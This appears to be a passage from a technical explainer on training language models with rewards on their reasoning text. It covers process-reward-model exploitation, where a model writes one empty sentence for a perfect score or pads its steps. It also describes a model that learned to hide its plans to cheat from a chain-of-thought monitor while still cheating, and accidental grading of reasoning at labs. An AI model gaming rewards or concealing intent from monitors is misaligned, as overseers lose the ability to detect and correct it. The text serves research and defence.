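Yu and colleagues tried supervised training first. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write explanations as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a few of these explanations, without the final answers, and then continued training it with answer rewards as before. The figures are approximate values at the end of training.

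| Explanations | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The untrained model probably wrote too few useful chains on these tasks for answer rewards to strengthen.

The other remedy needs no explanations from a stronger model. The researchers added either the sufficiency score or the causal importance score to the answer reward:

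r = r_answer + α·SR or r = r_answer + β·CIR.

With α or β set to 1, both measures improved and accuracy stayed about the same. On tasks the model could almost never solve, the added rewards did not reliably raise accuracy, because they contain no information about the task.

Each added reward has an obvious shortcut. A model could raise sufficiency by writing a fuller explanation of an answer it had already computed, without changing how it computed the answer. It could raise causal importance by giving wrong answers until it had written a particular closing phrase, which would make the answer depend on the phrase even though the phrase adds no reasoning. The results are some evidence against both shortcuts, because rewarding either measure generally raised the other too. The stricter version of sufficiency, which ignores paraphrases of the question, also rose, so the gain did not come only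 from repeating the question.

### High PRM scores without correct answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems, using a PRM's score as the only reward. With a small PRM from the Skywork family, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, then stop. With this PRM, the researchers scored each solution by its lowest step score, so one harmless sentence was enough for a perfect score.

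To measure how much of the Skywork gain came from wording, they rephrased the trained model's solutions to unseen problems from AIME 2025 and kept the mathematics unchanged. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rephrasing. Style therefore accounted for

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

of the gain. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but that doesn't mean the reasoning had improved, since the model still solved almost nothing in training.

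Rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the scores of a larger Skywork PRM and the Qwen PRM by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. A PRM's scores can thus be stable under most rewording and still be higher for a few wordings, which training will find because it searches for the text with the highest score. Changes in content did not always lower scores much. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen PRM's average score by 0.78 but the Skywork PRM's by only 0.15. Removing the question lowered the Qwen PRM's average by 0.07 and the Skywork PRM's by 0.20.

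Resistance to one kind of attack did not predict resistance to another. An automated search for additions to flawed solutions raised the smallest Skywork PRM's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same search did not raise the Qwen PRM's score, but the Qwen PRM was the one that rewarded the single empty sentence.

The experiment was a harsh test because the model was too weak to solve most of these problems, which left it few correct solutions to learn from, and nothing else in the reward favoured a correct answer. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with an answer check, which would at least have withheld credit for the missing answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that such combinations are hard to calibrate and that the two signals can conflict.

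### Padded, reordered and confident-sounding steps

A simpler test, which requires no model training, is to change existing solutions and see how their scores change. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) did this in *EST-PRM* with 4,687 solutions and five PRMs. They added redundant steps, reordered independent steps, or added phrases expressing confidence. None of these changes should affect whether a solution is correct. The table shows the correlation between score and correctness before the changes, how far it fell afterward, and the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%.

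| PRM | Correlation before | Fall, padded | Fall, reordered | Score rose, padded (%) | Score rose, reordered (%) | Score rose, confident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4 | 32.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6 | 21.5 | 13.9 |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8 | 30.2 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8 | 15.1 | 8.1 |
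| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Confident phrases lowered the correlation least, by at most 0.02. RLHFlow's PRM looks robust only because its scores were already weakly related to correctness.

The effect of padding depends on how a developer combines the step scores. If a solution's score is the average over k steps, with mean r̄, and m added steps have the mean r′, the score changes by

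m / (k + m) × (r′ − r̄).

The four jacket steps average 0.885. Adding four restatements scored at 0.99 each would raise the average to 0.938, even though the doubtful tax step remains. The minimum would stay at 0.60 if the original steps kept their scores. Averaging therefore rewards padding, while the minimum and the sum of logarithms favour writing as little as possible.

Three annotators checked 500 of the altered solutions and found the reasoning still valid in 96.4% of the padded ones but only 88.7% of the reordered ones. The researchers removed the invalid cases they found, but some probably remain in the full set, so part of the fall after reordering may have occurred because reordering made the reasoning invalid. The alterations were also fixed in advance, whereas a model in training could adapt to the PRM and combine several of them.

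Shihab and colleagues tried three simple defences on Math-Shepherd. Taking the lower of the scores from the PRM and a second model worked best, with an AUROC of 0.72 for detecting altered solutions. A length penalty helped against padding but not against reordering, which doesn't change the length.

### Rewards for agreement with a source text

When a model answers questions about a document, training can reward each step that agrees with the document. Two research groups published methods of this kind in 2026. Both named their method FaithRL and call a step "faithful" if the evidence supports it.

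*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies small reasoning models. In one of the paper's runs, rewarding only the answer made final answers agree better with the source but chains of thought agree less well. The paper's method gives every token a reward of −1 if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, each sentence of the reasoning gets +1 if a checking model finds support for it in the document and −1 otherwise. When a sentence fails the check, the reasoning model also writes a new continuation from the text before that sentence, so that training can compare the two versions.

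The models responded by writing sentences that were correct but added nothing. To discourage this, the researchers find the most similar earlier sentence for each supported one. If the similarity exceeds 0.9, the reward becomes

max(0, 1 − 0.2L),

where L counts how many times the model has already restated that earlier sentence, including this time. The first near-copy earns 0.8 and the fifth earns nothing. A separate penalty covers repeated phrases.

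In the smallest DeepSeek model tested, removing the penalty for empty steps lowered the share of supported answers from 79.8% to 77.9% and accuracy from 62.3 to 61.1. Removing the rewritten continuations lowered them much further, to 67.2% and 54.3. The penalty for near-copies would also miss a sentence that is new, true and irrelevant.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses irrelevant sentences by counting a step as supported only if it relies on evidence that the question requires. Its GRPO update makes only supported steps more likely in solutions with a positive advantage, and only unsupported steps less likely in the others, so a later mistake does not make sound earlier steps less likely. During training, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's steps that were supported rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO brought no meaningful improvement.

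On its own, this change to the update lowered the rate of correct answers from 82.8% to 77.8%. The researchers combined it with a reward that discourages guessing. If x₀ and y₀ are the model's starting rates of correct and wrong answers, a correct answer earns y₀, an unnecessary "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −x₀. On one of the test sets, the starting rates were 0.592 and 0.163, so guessing has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds 0.592/(0.592 + 0.163), or 78%. The full method gave 82.4% correct answers and cut the rate of wrong ones from 14.4% to 7.3%. It needs questions for which someone has already marked the required evidence.

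Agreement with a source differs from faithfulness to the computation. Suppose a shop's notice states a jacket's price, discount and tax, and the model has memorized the total from its training data. Both methods would still reward it for writing four lines that the notice supports. If the model instead misread the discount as 20% and calculated from that, both methods would treat the misreading as unfaithful, even though the text accurately recorded what the model did. Nie and colleagues note that a model may reach correct answers through remembered knowledge or shortcuts, even when its written steps are unsupported.

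### The dispute over rewarding reasoning text

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues expected step rewards to make models more accurate and also safer, because process supervision "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought". But they trained only the reward models and left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged, so they could not observe how a model behaves when it is trained with rewards for its own reasoning.

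Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a model under this kind of pressure. The model had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often stated its plan in the chain of thought, where a monitoring model could read it. When the researchers strongly penalised such thoughts, the model learned to stop mentioning the cheating but continued to cheat.

The two positions concern different kinds of text. In a mathematics solution, the steps are the work, and a model can raise its reward by correcting them. A stated plan to cheat is evidence about the model, which can avoid the penalty just as well by leaving the plan unstated as by abandoning it. The distinction is less clear when a model writes "I'll guess 74.80 and see whether it fits". A PRM might score this line low and a tidy derivation high. The model could then learn to guess silently and add the derivation afterwards, as in chain D.

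Yu and colleagues tested added rewards for sufficiency and causal importance. The sufficiency reward depends on what the chain says, so it can favour some wordings over others. The causal importance reward depends only on how the model's answer changes when the chain is cut short, so it does not directly penalise an admission.

### Laboratory policies and accidents

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, OpenAI said it did not train against the chain of thought, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said whether they did. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supported protecting the chain of thought because monitoring it can be far more effective at finding misbehaviour than monitoring actions and final outputs alone.

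Both OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed that they had accidentally exposed reasoning text to graders. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists Anthropic's incidents. During the training of Claude Mythos, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. The essay argues that the exposure significantly reduces confidence that the models' reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave.

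OpenAI found its own cases after it built a system that scans training runs for this mistake. In some runs, the models that graded responses could also read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses in question. OpenAI investigated and concluded that substantial harm was unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the main evidence:

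- Access to the chain of thought had no easily measurable effect on the grades.
- OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.
- OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error, and the score was unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments with deliberate grading of reasoning text, various amounts of training did not change the properties that OpenAI measured. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

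Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. It mainly objected that the tests could miss a small or rare effect. The tests compared a grader that saw the reasoning with one that did not. These agreed about as often as two graders that did not see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. If the two graders that did not see it disagreed 3% of the time, a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning text would go unnoticed.

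In the reviewer's example, a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. They would make up 0.0015% of all responses (the review's own figure is ten times too high). The model might learn never to mention the goal, while its monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer saw about a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed a statement like this, and thought the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The risk depends heavily on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI used, which the company keeps secret. If the run was very large, even a tiny share of it could involve more training than most published experiments.

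Hiding the chain of thought from graders may not be enough to protect it. Redwood Research points out that models also learn from the outputs of earlier models, whose reasoning may already hide something, and that rewards on final responses can change the reasoning before them. Redwood thinks it very plausible that both effects matter more than the small share of accidental grading.

### Signs to watch during training

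A developer who uses step scores as a reward can repeat the same tests at several checkpoints, on problems that are not in the training set:

| Sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The PRM score rises but accuracy does not | The model exploits the PRM | Score the same solutions with a different PRM and an answer check |
| Rephrasing lowers the score more than it did before training | The reward favours wording | Rephrase a sample from each checkpoint |
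| Solutions shrink sharply or repeat themselves | Empty steps earn the reward | Count steps and near-copies, and read a sample |
| The model is already sure of its answer before it writes | The answer no longer depends on the text | Cut the chains short, and train a copy to answer directly |
| The model mentions hints less often but uses them as much as before | The text hides an influence | Add known hints and measure use and mention separately |
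| A grader's input includes the chain of thought | A technical error exposes it | Scan grader inputs automatically during every run |

Suppose a model uses the hints in 40% of cases before training and mentions 80% of those uses. If it still uses hints in 40% of cases after training but mentions only 30% of those uses, its behaviour is the same but a monitor can detect much less of it. If use falls to 5%, the training has changed the behaviour itself. OpenAI has released some of its monitorability tests and the code for computing the score, but left out tests that rely on private or restricted data.

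Such tests provide little information about very rare statements like the one in Redwood Research's example. If a statement appears in 0.1% of a model's chains, a sample of 1,000 chains has a 37% chance of missing it. A developer needs about 3,000 chains for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and has to collect them before training begins, because the model may stop writing it afterwards.
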